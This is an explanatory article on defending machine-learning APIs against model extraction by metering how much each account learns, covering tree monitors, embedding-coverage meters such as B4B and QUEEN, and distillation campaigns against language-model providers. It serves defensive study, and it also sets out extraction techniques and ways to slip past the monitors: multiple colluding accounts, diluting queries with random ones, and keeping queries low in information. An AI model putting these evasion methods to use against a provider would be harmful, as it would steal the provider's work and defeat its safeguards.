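# Metering how much each client learns about a model, instead of counting queries

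## Why query counts misstate what a client has learned

Companies often sell access to their machine learning models through an application programming interface (API). A client sends an input, or query, and the model runs on the provider's servers and returns an answer. The provider keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. But every answer reveals some information about the model, and a client who collects enough answers can build a copy. This is usually called model extraction, or model stealing.

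The simplest protection is a cap on the number of queries each client may send. A cap is easy to run and customers understand it, but it counts every query equally, even though one query can reveal thousands of times more than another. Since about 2017, researchers have worked on methods that estimate leakage, which is how much a client can infer about the model from the answers so far. These methods keep a running total for each client and tighten the service as it grows. Nobody can observe leakage directly, so all of them estimate it through some proxy.

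### Who extracts models, and what they keep

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied models from the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. They had trained the target models themselves, as stand-ins for a victim's. They suggested that a client might copy a model to avoid paying per query, to recover private training data, or to learn how to evade a spam filter by studying a copy of it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides such motives into theft, where the copy itself is the goal, and reconnaissance, where the copy is used to attack the original.

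In 2026, the extractors that worry large providers are mostly rival developers who use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling another provider's model through its API without permission is a form of extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models, mainly targeting coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and estimated the total at billions of tokens, the word fragments that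 language models read and write. Both figures come from the accusers.

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, list four things an extractor can obtain: the training settings, the architecture, the learned parameters, and an approximation of the model's behaviour. For language models, Zhao, Gong and Li (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, separate the extraction of functionality from attempts to recover training data or hidden prompts. Distillers want functionality, and leakage estimates are meant to track it. The extractor keeps the query-answer pairs, and the model trained on them, after the provider closes the account. For this reason Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, argue that watermarks and other ways of recognising a stolen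 copy come too late, and that a defence should act while the queries are still arriving.

### Task accuracy and fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two measures of how good a copy is. Task accuracy is the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs from the task, and fidelity is the probability that it gives the same answer as the original. The two can differ when the original makes mistakes. Suppose the original classifies 90 images out of 100 correctly. A copy that classifies all 100 correctly has higher task accuracy than the original but only 90% fidelity. A copy that gives the same answers as the original, including the ten errors, has 100% fidelity but only 90% task accuracy. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, where the copy and the original agree on every possible input.

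A competitor who wants a working product cares about task accuracy, while someone probing a fraud filter cares about fidelity to the filter because they are looking for its mistakes. Fidelity is also harder to achieve. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images with the original's training procedure and random seeds. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of test images but only 65.7% of random inputs. Small numerical differences in the hardware were enough to cause the disagreements.

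Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in a statistical theory of model stealing, point out that the extractor and the provider may judge a copy by different criteria. An extractor who wants one narrow skill may be satisfied with a copy that the provider, judging it on the whole range of inputs, would call a failure. So a leakage figure such as "40% extracted" means little until the provider specifies what kind of copy it means.

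### Where the count goes wrong

The clearest case is a linear model that returns exact scores. Take logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. It multiplies each of n input features by a weight, adds a constant, and squashes the result into a probability:

f(x) = σ(w·x + β), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The client can undo the squashing, so each answer gives one linear equation in the n weights and the constant. There are n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 queries are enough to solve for them, provided that no equation follows from the others. With two features, the input (0, 0) gives the constant, (1, 0) gives the constant plus the first weight, and (0, 1) gives the constant plus the second weight. After those three answers, the client can compute every later answer without querying the model.

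Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on real and synthetic data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy a model, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. On Google's service at the time, the attack would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of the size of the original's training set. A cap of 1,000 queries a day would have let one client extract the average model more than twenty times a day. For this reason, Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues left linear models out of the early leakage monitor they describe in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (2017). They focused on decision trees and neural networks, where the number of queries varies and there is time to issue a warning.

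A query count can overstate what a client has learned. If a client sends the same query 1,000 times to a deterministic model, one that always gives the same answer to the same input, the client learns something only from the first answer, but the count is 1,000. A faulty script that keeps resubmitting a request would reach the cap even though the client had learned almost nothing.

A repeated query is informative if the answers contain randomness. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *ModelGuard* that when a provider adds random noise to a model's answers, a client can ask the same thing many times and average the noise away. For the linear case with independent noise on each answer, Wang and colleagues give the number of queries needed for a squared error of ε as proportional to 1/ε, whereas about n exact answers would reveal the model. Language models usually pick their words partly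 at random, so repeating a query to one can be informative.

Most real extraction lies between these cases, where the query count is still a poor measure of what the client has learned. Jagielski and colleagues extracted a classifier of photographed house numbers in two ways. Plain training on 4,000 of the original's answers gave a copy with 94.3% accuracy. A technique that also learns from unlabelled photographs reached 95.8% with only 250 answers, because the extractor already had the photographs and needed far less from the model. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) lists attacks on a classifier of small colour images (the CIFAR-10 data set) that range from under 10,000 queries, for an extractor with suitable images of its own, to 20 million, for one that has to synthesise every input. A provider sees the queries but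 not what data the extractor already has, so any estimate of leakage includes a guess about that data.

A client can also make many queries and learn very little. Jagielski and colleagues construct small two-layer networks that output zero everywhere except in a tiny region of the input space. If each feature has 256 possible values and the region depends on four features, a client may need on the order of 256⁴ queries, about four billion, to determine the network exactly. These networks are artificial, but they show that there is no fixed ratio between the number of queries and how much a client learns.

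### Choosing the informative queries

An extractor learns more from a query by choosing it based on earlier answers. Machine learning researchers call this active learning. They developed it to reduce the expense of human labeling by having the learner request only the labels that help most.

*Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) explains the gain from choosing queries with a model that labels points on a line, negative below some threshold and positive above it. If the line runs from 0 to 1 and the learner wants the threshold to within 0.001, it needs about a thousand random examples. A learner that can choose its queries needs only ten, because it can ask about 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the remaining interval. For an error of ε, a learner needs roughly 1/ε random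 examples or roughly log(1/ε) chosen ones, so the gap widens as the learner demands more precision.

The main observation of Chandrasekaran and colleagues is that model extraction is active learning with the provider's model supplying the labels. They use the version of active learning in which the learner can invent its inputs instead of drawing them from real data, since an API client can send whatever it likes. Any algorithm that learns a class of models to error ε with q such queries can therefore be used unchanged to extract any model in that class, with the same number of queries and the same chance of success. This lets an extractor use decades of work on efficient learning. At Amazon's prices, Chandrasekaran and colleagues could extract most linear classifiers for $0.09 from labels alone. When the server gave wrong labels at random, the cost rose to $3.65.

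Invented inputs can expose an extractor because they often look nothing like ordinary use. A provider can notice many queries close to a decision boundary, the line where the model switches from one label to another. But extraction can also be efficient with ordinary inputs, as in the house-number experiment, where the 250 queries were ordinary photographs of house numbers.

### Richer answers reveal more

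The form of the answer matters as much as the choice of query. Jagielski and colleagues rank a classifier's outputs by how much they disclose: the winning label alone, the label with a confidence score, scores for the few most likely labels, scores for all labels, and finally the raw numbers from which the model computes the scores. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy linear models that returned exact probabilities. With labels alone, an active learning method needed 827 queries to match the original on over 99% of inputs, and an older method, which searches for the decision boundary one feature at a time, needed about 2,050. When a model distinguishes several classes, one answer with all the probabilities supplies several equations, so 265 queries were enough to recover a five-class model with 530 parameters almost perfectly.

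Trimming the output does not always help, though. When Jagielski and colleagues extracted a large image classifier with 1,000 labels, copies that saw only the five highest probabilities were about as accurate as copies that saw all of them.

A query counter records every answer as one query, even though some answers reveal much more about a model than others. Some services return an embedding, the vector that a neural network assigns to an input so that similar inputs lie close together. Dubiński and colleagues argue that models that return embeddings are easier to extract than ordinary classifiers, because each answer consists of many numbers instead of one label. Text from a language model can contain even more information, especially if it includes the model's reasoning. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), OpenAI described operators who tried to make its models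 reproduce their hidden reasoning, which can contain information that the final answer leaves out. One answer that includes this reasoning may be as useful to a developer training a rival model as a great many answers without it.

### What a leakage meter consists of

A leakage meter replaces the query count with an estimate of how much the client's answers reveal. Every design has an estimator, a running total for each account, and a response that depends on the total. In the system of Dziedzic and colleagues, one component scores the incoming queries by how much their answers would reveal, and a server adds the score to the account's total. Before receiving the answer, the client's computer must solve a puzzle, which is harder for higher totals. The server has to store only one number per account. An ordinary query cap fits the same scheme, with an estimator that scores every answer as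 1.

The leakage budget is the estimated leakage that triggers a response, which can be mild or severe. Kesarwani and colleagues only send the model's owner a warning. Dubiński and colleagues add noise to the answers, and mention higher prices, delays, extra computation and reserved disk space as alternatives. Each account has its own leakage total, so a client with many accounts can divide its leakage among them. Tang and colleagues name this as the main weakness of the approach.

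The estimators fall into three families. Surrogate methods train a stand-in model on the client's query-answer pairs and check how closely it matches the original, as Kesarwani and colleagues did for decision trees. Coverage methods estimate what share of the model's input space or embedding space the client has reached, which Dubiński and colleagues do by sorting embeddings into buckets. Per-answer methods score how much each answer reveals and add up the scores. Dziedzic and colleagues take their scoring method from research on data privacy.

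All of them rely on honest and extracting clients asking different things. Dubiński and colleagues expect an honest client to work on one task, whose inputs occupy a small region of the embedding space, while an extractor's queries cover most of it. In their experiments, Dziedzic and colleagues represent an honest client as one who sends random examples of the kind of data the model was built for. Systems that try to detect extractors outright also rely on the two kinds of client behaving differently. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, assume that an account's queries are either all legitimate or a complete extraction attempt. Tang and colleagues, discussing detectors, consider it a strong assumption that honest and extracting clients send differently distributed queries.

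A meter can estimate what a client has learned without assuming that extractors learn more than honest clients. If an honest client and an extractor send the same queries to the same model, they receive the same information, and the meter should give them equal totals. The assumption matters when the meter is used to enforce a budget, because a budget can stop extractors without stopping other clients only if extractors reach larger totals.

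Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives an upper limit on how often a monitor that sees only queries can catch an extractor. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some honest group of accounts sends queries with the same statistical pattern as the extractor's. If the monitor raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the extractor at most α/π of the time. For example, if such a group appears one week in five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor will catch the extractor at most 5% of the time. A better estimator does not raise this limit, but the provider can raise it by accepting more false alarms or by finding evidence other than the queries.

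## Tracking a client's progress on tree models

Kesarwani and colleagues, at IBM Research India and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, designed the first system to report how much of a model each account could have copied. They designed it for a cloud service where a model's owner uploads the model, a cloud company runs it, and clients pay for each query. The cloud company would also run the monitor and give the owner an "extraction status" for each account, a percentage that should rise as the account's answers make a better copy possible. The owner would set a threshold and receive a warning when an account passed it. They suggested that owners could also use the status to set prices.

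Two methods estimate how much a client has learned about a decision tree. One trains a surrogate model on the answers the client receives. The other measures how much of the input space the client's queries span.

### How a decision tree sorts its inputs

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each on one feature. Each result determines the next test, until the path ends at a leaf, which holds the predicted label. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024), a paper on explaining automated decisions, gives an example with imaginary creatures who apply for credit. None of those who earn under 10 coins a month is creditworthy, so when the learning algorithm splits the data by salary, it can end the low-salary branch with a leaf labelled "not creditworthy" and only has to keep splitting the others.

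If the features are numbers, each leaf covers a box in the input space. For example, a tree that tests whether salary is below 10 and, if not, whether age is above 30 divides the plane into three rectangles.

At each step, a tree-learning algorithm chooses the split that best separates the labels in its sample. A different sample can therefore produce a different tree, even if the same process assigned all the labels. Two trees with different splits may still classify nearly everything alike, so it is hard to judge a copy by comparing its splits with the original's. Kesarwani and colleagues instead compare how well the two trees sort a common set of examples.

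### Scoring a surrogate tree by information gain

In the surrogate method, the monitor trains a decision tree on all of an account's query-answer pairs, as a stand-in for the copy the client could have trained. The owner supplies a validation set of labelled examples that resemble the training data. The monitor runs these examples through the tree and checks how well its leaves separate the labels.

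The yardstick is entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. If a share pᵢ of the items in a set S has label i, the entropy is

H(S) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

It is 0 when all items have the same label. With two labels it reaches its maximum, 1 bit, when they are equally common. A tree T divides S into subsets S_l, one for each leaf l. Kesarwani and colleagues define the tree's information gain as the entropy that this division removes:

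Gain(S, T) = H(S) − Σ (|S_l| / |S|) × H(S_l).

The extraction status compares the surrogate's gain with that of the owner's tree:

Status = 100 × Gain(S, T_surrogate) / Gain(S, T_owner).

Suppose the validation set has 100 items, 50 labelled "yes" and 50 "no", so its entropy is 1 bit. The surrogate has two leaves. One receives 45 yes and 15 no items, with an entropy of 0.811 bits, and the other receives 5 yes and 35 no, with an entropy of 0.544 bits. The weighted average is 0.6 × 0.811 + 0.4 × 0.544 = 0.704 bits, so the surrogate's information gain is about 0.30 bits. If the owner's tree has a gain of 0.80 bits, the account's extraction status is about 37%.

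In this example the surrogate labels 80 of the 100 items correctly, but its status is only 37%. A tree that gains 0.80 bits would label about 97 correctly if it made equally many errors on both labels. Kesarwani and colleagues found that information gain tracks the accuracy of a client's tree as the tree receives more data, but the two are on different scales. An owner who wants a warning when copies reach 80% accuracy has to work out which status corresponds to that accuracy.

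Information gain can also overstate a client's progress. A leaf that receives a single validation item has zero entropy, whatever label it predicts, so a surrogate with many tiny leaves can score well without predicting well. The risk is greatest with small validation sets. Kesarwani and colleagues used 5–10% of each data set for validation, and their smallest data set had 412 records, so its validation set had only 21 to 41 items for five labels.

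They also proposed a check on the validation set. The owner trains a tree on the validation set alone and calculates what share of the training data's entropy this tree removes. If the share is low, the validation set is a poor sample of what the model has learned, and the owner should trust the status less. The owner can run this check privately, without showing the training data to the cloud company.

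### Measuring the boxes that queries span

The surrogate method has to store every query and keep retraining trees. To avoid this, Kesarwani and colleagues devised a second method that keeps only a small table for each account, an early form of coverage measurement. The table has a row for each leaf of the owner's tree and a column for each feature. Each cell holds the lowest and highest values of that feature among the account's queries that reached that leaf. For a tree with 50 leaves and 10 features, the table holds 1,000 numbers, however many queries the account sends.

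The lowest and highest values define a box inside each leaf. Its volume V_l is the product of the ranges:

V_l = Π (max_j − min_j), over all features j.

For each class c, the monitor adds up the boxes in the leaves that predict c and divides by V_c, the total volume of those leaves. It then weights each class by its share p_c of the training data:

Status = 100 × Σ p_c × (Σ V_l / V_c).

Take a tree with two features that both run from 0 to 10, and a single split at 4 on the first feature. The "no" leaf has an area of 40 and the "yes" leaf an area of 60. An account sends queries at (1, 2), (3, 4) and (2, 7), which all reach the "no" leaf. They span 1 to 3 on the first feature and 2 to 7 on the second, so their bounding box has an area of 10, a quarter of the leaf. Suppose the account's other queries span 40% of the "yes" leaf, and 70% of the training data has the label "no". The status is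 then 0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 40% = 29.5%.

The monitor counts a whole leaf as extracted after two queries at opposite corners, such as (0, 0) and (4, 10). This is correct if the answers identify the leaf that each query reached, as BigML's did. Every leaf is a box, so a client who knows that both corners belong to one leaf can infer that everything between them does too. If the client sees only labels, the monitor overestimates what the client has learned, because the client knows the labels of just two points and a region with a different label might lie between them.

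The box method can also underestimate what a client has learned. If an account never varies one of the features, that feature's range is zero, which makes every volume zero even after thousands of queries. The volumes also shrink as the number of features grows. When ten random queries land in a leaf, they span on average 9/11 of its width on each feature. That amounts to 67% of the leaf's volume with two features, but less than 0.1% with 37, the number in the largest data set that Kesarwani and colleagues used. A real leaf may depend on only three or four of those features, so the client could know its rule well while the table shows almost no progress.

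The box method leaves out categorical features, such as a person's occupation, because they have no minimum, maximum or distance, and therefore no volume. Kesarwani and colleagues reported only the surrogate method's results for a data set with several such features.

### Searching for the accounts that know most together

A client with several accounts can keep each one below the threshold. Kesarwani and colleagues therefore also calculated a joint status, which is the status a group of accounts would have if they pooled their answers. In the surrogate method, the monitor trains one tree on all the group's query-answer pairs, and in the box method it combines the group's tables. If it does so by taking the lowest minimum and the highest maximum, two accounts that each sent one query, at opposite corners of a leaf, would together cover the leaf completely, though each alone would have a status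 of zero.

The owner does not know which accounts to group, so the monitor has to search for the k accounts with the highest joint status. An exhaustive search trains a tree for every possible group, which is about 8 trillion trees for 1,000 accounts and groups of five. At a thousandth of a second per tree, the search would take about 260 years.

Kesarwani and colleagues replaced the exhaustive search with a greedy one. The monitor begins with the account that has the highest status. It then tries adding each remaining account, keeps the one that raises the joint status most, and repeats this until it has k accounts. For 1,000 accounts and k = 5, this takes 1,000 + 999 + 998 + 997 + 996 = 4,990 trees, or about five seconds at the same speed.

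The greedy search can miss the best group. Suppose all of one account's answers were "yes" and all of another's were "no". A surrogate trained on either account alone has a single leaf and gains nothing, but one trained on both might gain a lot. A greedy search for the best pair starts with the account that has the highest status on its own, so it never tries these two together.

A high joint status is also weak evidence that the accounts belong to one client. The search finds the accounts whose pooled answers would reveal most about the model, whether or not anyone pools them. It always ranks some group first, and among thousands of honest accounts, the top group of five may cover much of the model by chance. IBM applied for a patent on the idea in May 2018 and received it in March 2024, under the title *Providing the status of model extraction in the presence of colluding users* (Kesarwani,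 Arya and Mehta, 2024).

### Tests on four BigML trees

Kesarwani and colleagues tested both methods on four trees that Tramèr and colleagues had trained and deployed on BigML.

| Data set | What the tree predicts | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Tax Pattern | US state, from tax records | 191,283 | 37 | 51 |
| GSS Survey | How happy a person is | 51,020 | 7 | 3 |
| Email Importance | Whether Gmail marks a message as important | 4,709 | 14 | 2 |
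| Steak Survey | How a person likes steak cooked | 412 | 12 | 5 |

Kesarwani and colleagues simulated two kinds of extractor. One sent random inputs and trained a tree on the answers. The other used the path-finding attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which finds each leaf's rule in turn by searching for the leaf's boundaries. Kesarwani and colleagues measured true progress by the fidelity of the extractor's copy on test examples.

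Early in the path-finding attack, the surrogate method reported more progress than the extractor had made. The attack uses its queries only to work out the rules of one leaf after another, whereas the monitor's tree was trained on every answer at once. The higher estimate was in a sense correct, because the answers already allowed a better copy than the extractor had built. With more queries, the reported progress came closer to the extractor's fidelity. The box method followed fidelity more closely throughout, for both kinds of extractor, because it depends less on how the queries are distributed.

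To test the joint status, Kesarwani and colleagues ran ten path-finding extractors at the same time and used the box method with the greedy search. After 1,000 queries from each account, the highest status was 28% for one account, 51% for three accounts together, and 69% for five. A threshold of 50% would have triggered a warning about the group of three but not about any single account.

Five accounts had sent five times as many queries as one, but their joint status was only about 2.5 times as high. The extractors all ran the same attack on the same tree, so their boxes presumably overlapped. The percentages are the monitor's estimates of coverage and don't directly measure how good a copy five accounts could have trained. All ten accounts were extractors, so the experiment also doesn't show how high the joint status of five honest accounts would be.

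### An earlier monitor for tree boundaries

Earlier in 2017, *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck) described a different monitor for the same path-finding attack. To find where a leaf ends, the attack sends queries closer and closer to the boundary, so an unusually large share of them fall near boundaries. Researchers in digital watermarking, which hides identifying marks in images and other media, had already used this pattern to catch people probing a watermark detector, and the paper applied it to decision trees.

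Quiring and colleagues' monitor draws a margin along the boundaries of each leaf and sets its width from the distribution of the training data. It calculates the share of queries that fell inside each leaf's margin, averages these shares over all leaves, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.3. When the researchers simulated honest clients with held-out examples from five small data sets, the average never exceeded 0.2.

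They then ran the attack with and without the monitor, which blocked the extractor after an alarm. In another test, the extractor sent 40 random queries for every useful one to dilute the pattern.

| Data set | Leaves (average) | Queries to copy the whole tree, no monitor | Leaves copied before blocking | Leaves copied with diluted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 20% | 46% |
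| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% |

The random queries helped little on two of the larger trees, because the monitor averages over leaves and the extractor has to keep the share low in almost all of them. An extractor that could draw the extra queries from a tenth of the training data did better, copying between 29% and 76% of the leaves. With half the data, it copied all five trees completely. The monitor therefore relies on the extractor not knowing what ordinary inputs look like.

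This system detects one style of attack and does not measure leakage. Its score is an average share, so it does not necessarily rise as a client learns more. A client who sends ordinary inputs and trains a tree on the answers could learn a lot without raising the score.

In the paper that introduced the PRADA detector, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) criticised the techniques of both Quiring and colleagues and Kesarwani and colleagues. They wrote that these techniques need linearly separated classes, and so would not work for neural networks or for inputs with many features. They added that the false alarm rate might be high, since an honest client can also explore large areas of the input space.

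The objection about boundaries applies to the margins and the box method, which both depend on where each leaf begins and ends. It applies less to the surrogate method, which needs only query-answer pairs, a validation set and a model to train. Quiring and colleagues tested for false alarms, but their honest clients sent examples from the same data set as the training data. Real clients whose inputs differ from the training data might look quite different. Kesarwani and colleagues reported no test with honest clients. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) later cited Juuti and colleagues as having proved the margin defence ineffective, but in the original passage Juuti and colleagues argue these objections without giving test results for the defence.

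### When the extractor learns better than the surrogate

The surrogate method assumes that the provider's surrogate is about as good as the copy the client could train from the same answers. A good surrogate shows that the answers are enough to train a good copy, but a client with a better learning method might train a good copy even when the surrogate is poor. A low status is therefore not strong evidence that an account is harmless.

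Kesarwani and colleagues found that, even with trees, the monitor's tree sometimes had lower fidelity than the path-finding extractor's copy. The attack's queries cluster around boundaries and do not resemble the training data, which makes them hard for an ordinary tree-learning algorithm to learn from. The extractor does not need that algorithm because it works out the rules of the leaves directly.

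The gap can be much larger when the original is not a tree. Suppose it is a logistic regression with two features that predicts "yes" when their sum is more than 1. A client who knows the form of the model can recover it exactly from three probabilities. A tree trained on the same three answers has at most three leaves, and its splits are parallel to the axes, so it can only approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. On a square with sides of length 1, a regular staircase needs 25 steps to reduce the disagreement to 1% of the area. The monitor would therefore report little progress even though the client had already recovered the model.

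Yan and colleagues argue that a decision tree is an unsuitable stand-in when the original model is too complex, because translating what a client knows into a tree loses information and the monitor's warnings come late. They tested this on a logistic regression that recognises spam from 46 features. The extractor repeatedly sent a set of 47 different queries. After 17 rounds, or about 800 queries, its copy agreed with the original on 69.90% of test examples, while the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues showed 29.47%. After 36 rounds, or about 1,700 queries, agreement was 89.94% and the monitor showed 60.04%, so an owner with a 60% threshold would have been warned only when agreement had reached about 90%.

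The developers of a rival monitor reported these figures, which compare two different scales. With two equally common labels and evenly spread errors, a copy that agrees with the original on 70% of items has a gain of about 0.12 bits, and one that agrees on 90% has a gain of about 0.53 bits. Measured against the original's own answers, those gains correspond to statuses of 12% and 53%, both lower than the monitor showed. If Yan and colleagues scored the trees by information gain, the difference in scale could explain the whole gap, and the experiment does not establish that the surrogate learned less than the extractor. It does show that an owner who reads the extraction status as a percentage of agreement can misjudge how closely a copy matches the model.

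Juuti and colleagues were studying attacks, but their results are better evidence that a weak surrogate can mislead a provider. They built handwritten-digit classifiers with one to five layers and extracted each one using copies of all five designs. Copies at least as complex as the original almost always did well. Simpler copies agreed with the original much less, and in some cases agreement fell below its starting level as the attack went on. A provider whose surrogate was too simple would see the same low agreement and might conclude that the account had learned little.

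Training methods matter as well as size. On a traffic-sign classifier, Juuti and colleagues used better training and better-chosen queries to raise agreement by 46 percentage points over an earlier attack. A monitor that imitated the earlier attack would have been out of date within a couple of years. An extractor may also have unlabelled data that the provider lacks, as in Jagielski and colleagues' house-number experiment. Yan and colleagues conclude that a monitor should be designed for an extractor as capable as the provider. Their own monitor compares the queries with the training data instead of training a surrogate.

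The client also chooses the queries, and therefore the data on which the provider trains its surrogate. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which presents an extraction attack, speculates that an informed extractor could escape the monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues by picking queries with lower information gain and keeping to a limited part of the input space. If the monitor's estimate is accurate, this extractor also learns less, which is what the owner wants. The evasion succeeds only to the extent that the extractor's copy improves in ways that the estimate misses.

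### Surrogates for neural networks

In their 2017 paper, Kesarwani and colleagues left neural networks to future work and planned to look for surrogates that would work for any type of model. The abstract of the version they presented at a security conference in 2018 reports results for neural networks as well as decision trees. Juuti and colleagues, citing the earlier work, objected that the approach cannot apply to neural networks at all, and the 2018 results weaken that objection. They do not answer Yan and colleagues, who two years later still considered trees a poor substitute for complex models.

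No one appears to have published a later system that meters each account by training a surrogate neural network on the answers it receives. One likely reason is training time. A small tree trains in a fraction of a second, but a network can take minutes or days, and the provider would have to retrain it as each account sent more queries. Even at one minute per network, a single greedy search for the five most knowledgeable of 1,000 accounts would take three and a half days on one machine. Later meters for neural networks mostly use quantities that they can update with each query, without training a new model.

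## Measuring coverage of a network's embedding space

The box method that Kesarwani and colleagues designed for decision trees needs only a small table for each account, but it fails on images and text. In the usual format, a photograph from the ImageNet dataset has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. If an account's queries span 99.9% of the range of each number, their bounding box still has only 0.999^150,528 of the total volume, which is less than 10⁻⁶⁵.

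Almost all of that volume is random static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of it. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimates that 26 to 43 variables are enough to describe how ImageNet photographs vary. Those variables are not individual pixels, so a provider can't just measure the ranges of a few dozen pixels.

Text has no minimum or maximum, and the words in two sentences don't reliably show how similar the sentences are. "I forgot my password" and "How do I get back into my account?" share only "I" and "my", though a customer-support model should treat them alike. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning.

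Since 2023, several systems have measured coverage in the embedding space of the provider's own network. The network has learned to place similar inputs close together, so an answer about one input also reveals something about its neighbours. Dubiński and colleagues point out that an encoder, a network that returns embeddings, gives similar embeddings for an image and altered versions of it. A client who sends ten such versions learns little more than a client who sends one, and the ten queries lie close together in embedding space.

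### How B4B estimates coverage

B4B, the system of Dubiński and colleagues, protects encoders that clients query through an API. For each query, it goes through four steps:

1. The encoder computes the embedding, which it has to do anyway to answer the client.
2. A hash function assigns the embedding to one of 4,096 buckets.
3. The monitor marks that bucket in the account's table. If the bucket already has a mark, nothing changes.
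4. The monitor divides the number of marked buckets by 4,096. The result is the account's coverage.

An ordinary hash function scatters similar inputs over unrelated buckets. B4B needs locality-sensitive hashing, which is likely to put similar inputs in the same bucket and unlikely to do so for different ones. It uses random projections for this. In the standard version, from Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, the provider draws a random vector r once and then computes one bit for every embedding u:

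h(u) = 1 if r·u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The vector r defines a plane through the origin, and the bit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. Two embeddings with an angle θ between them get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. Twelve random vectors give twelve bits, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible buckets. Two embeddings share a bucket if all twelve bits agree, which happens with probability (1 − θ/π)¹². This is about 50% for an angle of 10 degrees, 11% for 30 degrees, and 0.02% for 90 degrees.

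For example, if embeddings have two numbers, the random vectors (1, −2) and (3, 1) give four buckets. The embedding (4, 1) has products 2 and 13, so its code is 11. The embedding (5, 2) has products 1 and 17, so it lands in the same bucket. The embedding (−1, 2) has products −5 and −1, so its code is 00. These three queries have filled two of the four buckets, so the account's coverage is 50%.

The table takes 4,096 bits (512 bytes) per account, however many queries the account sends. Dubiński and colleagues also considered summing the distances between all pairs of an account's embeddings, which would require computing about five billion distances for 100,000 queries.

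### How many buckets to use

With too many buckets, hardly any two queries share one. A client that sends 1,000 different images fills about 1,000 buckets, whether the images all show dogs or come from every category, so the meter is just counting queries. With too few buckets, every client appears to cover much of the space. If there were only two, a client could reach 100% coverage with two queries.

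Dubiński and colleagues tried several numbers of buckets on SimSiam, an encoder trained on ImageNet. With 256 buckets, about 50,000 ImageNet queries filled them all. With 16,384, no data set filled more than 40% of them. They chose 4,096 as a middle ground and found it also suited a second encoder, DINO.

Measuring coverage with 16,384 buckets was still far from counting queries, since 40% of the buckets is about 6,600 and the accounts had sent tens of thousands of queries. The problem was that most of the scale went unused. Some of the empty buckets may be impossible to fill, because an encoder may not produce embeddings in every direction, so 40% coverage doesn't mean that 60% of the model remains to be learned.

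### What filled the buckets

Dubiński and colleagues represented honest clients with collections of clothing images, house numbers and small colour photographs. Each filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. They represented an extractor with ImageNet, which filled about 80% after roughly 100,000 queries. Images from LAION-5B, a huge web collection, also filled a large share, although they were not in the encoder's training data.

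These figures show how unevenly the embeddings are distributed. If every query landed in a random bucket, about 1,500 queries would fill 30% of the buckets and about 6,600 would fill 80%. The honest data sets needed more than 30 times as many queries, and ImageNet about 15 times as many. So coverage contains information about the queries that a count lacks.

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) later applied the same idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network, such as people in a social network or papers that cite each other. It replaces the random buckets with communities, which are groups of nodes with many links among themselves. An algorithm finds K communities in the training graph, and the monitor assigns each query to the community whose average embedding is closest. Coverage is the number of communities reached, divided by K. Without a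 defence, an extractor on one graph of 3,025 nodes needed only 226 queries to build a copy with over 83% accuracy, so a cap in the thousands of queries would not have stopped it.

### Weighting queries by how typical they are

B4B counts every new bucket equally, whereas *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives more weight to queries typical of a class. QUEEN protects classifiers and keeps a separate total for each class.

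QUEEN starts from the features that the classifier computes before it chooses a label. A small additional network maps them to points in a plane, so that inputs with the same label lie close together. For each class, the provider finds the centre c of the training examples and their average distance d from it. A query at point z then gets the sensitivity score

s(z) = ½ erfc((‖z − c‖ − d) / d),

where erfc is the complementary error function, a smooth curve that falls from 2 to 0. The score is 0.92 at the centre, 0.5 at distance d, and 0.08 at twice that distance.

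The monitor records a query only if it lies within d of the centre and no recorded query is within a small distance r of it. The total for the class is

Total = (r² / d²) × Σ s(z)², over all recorded queries.

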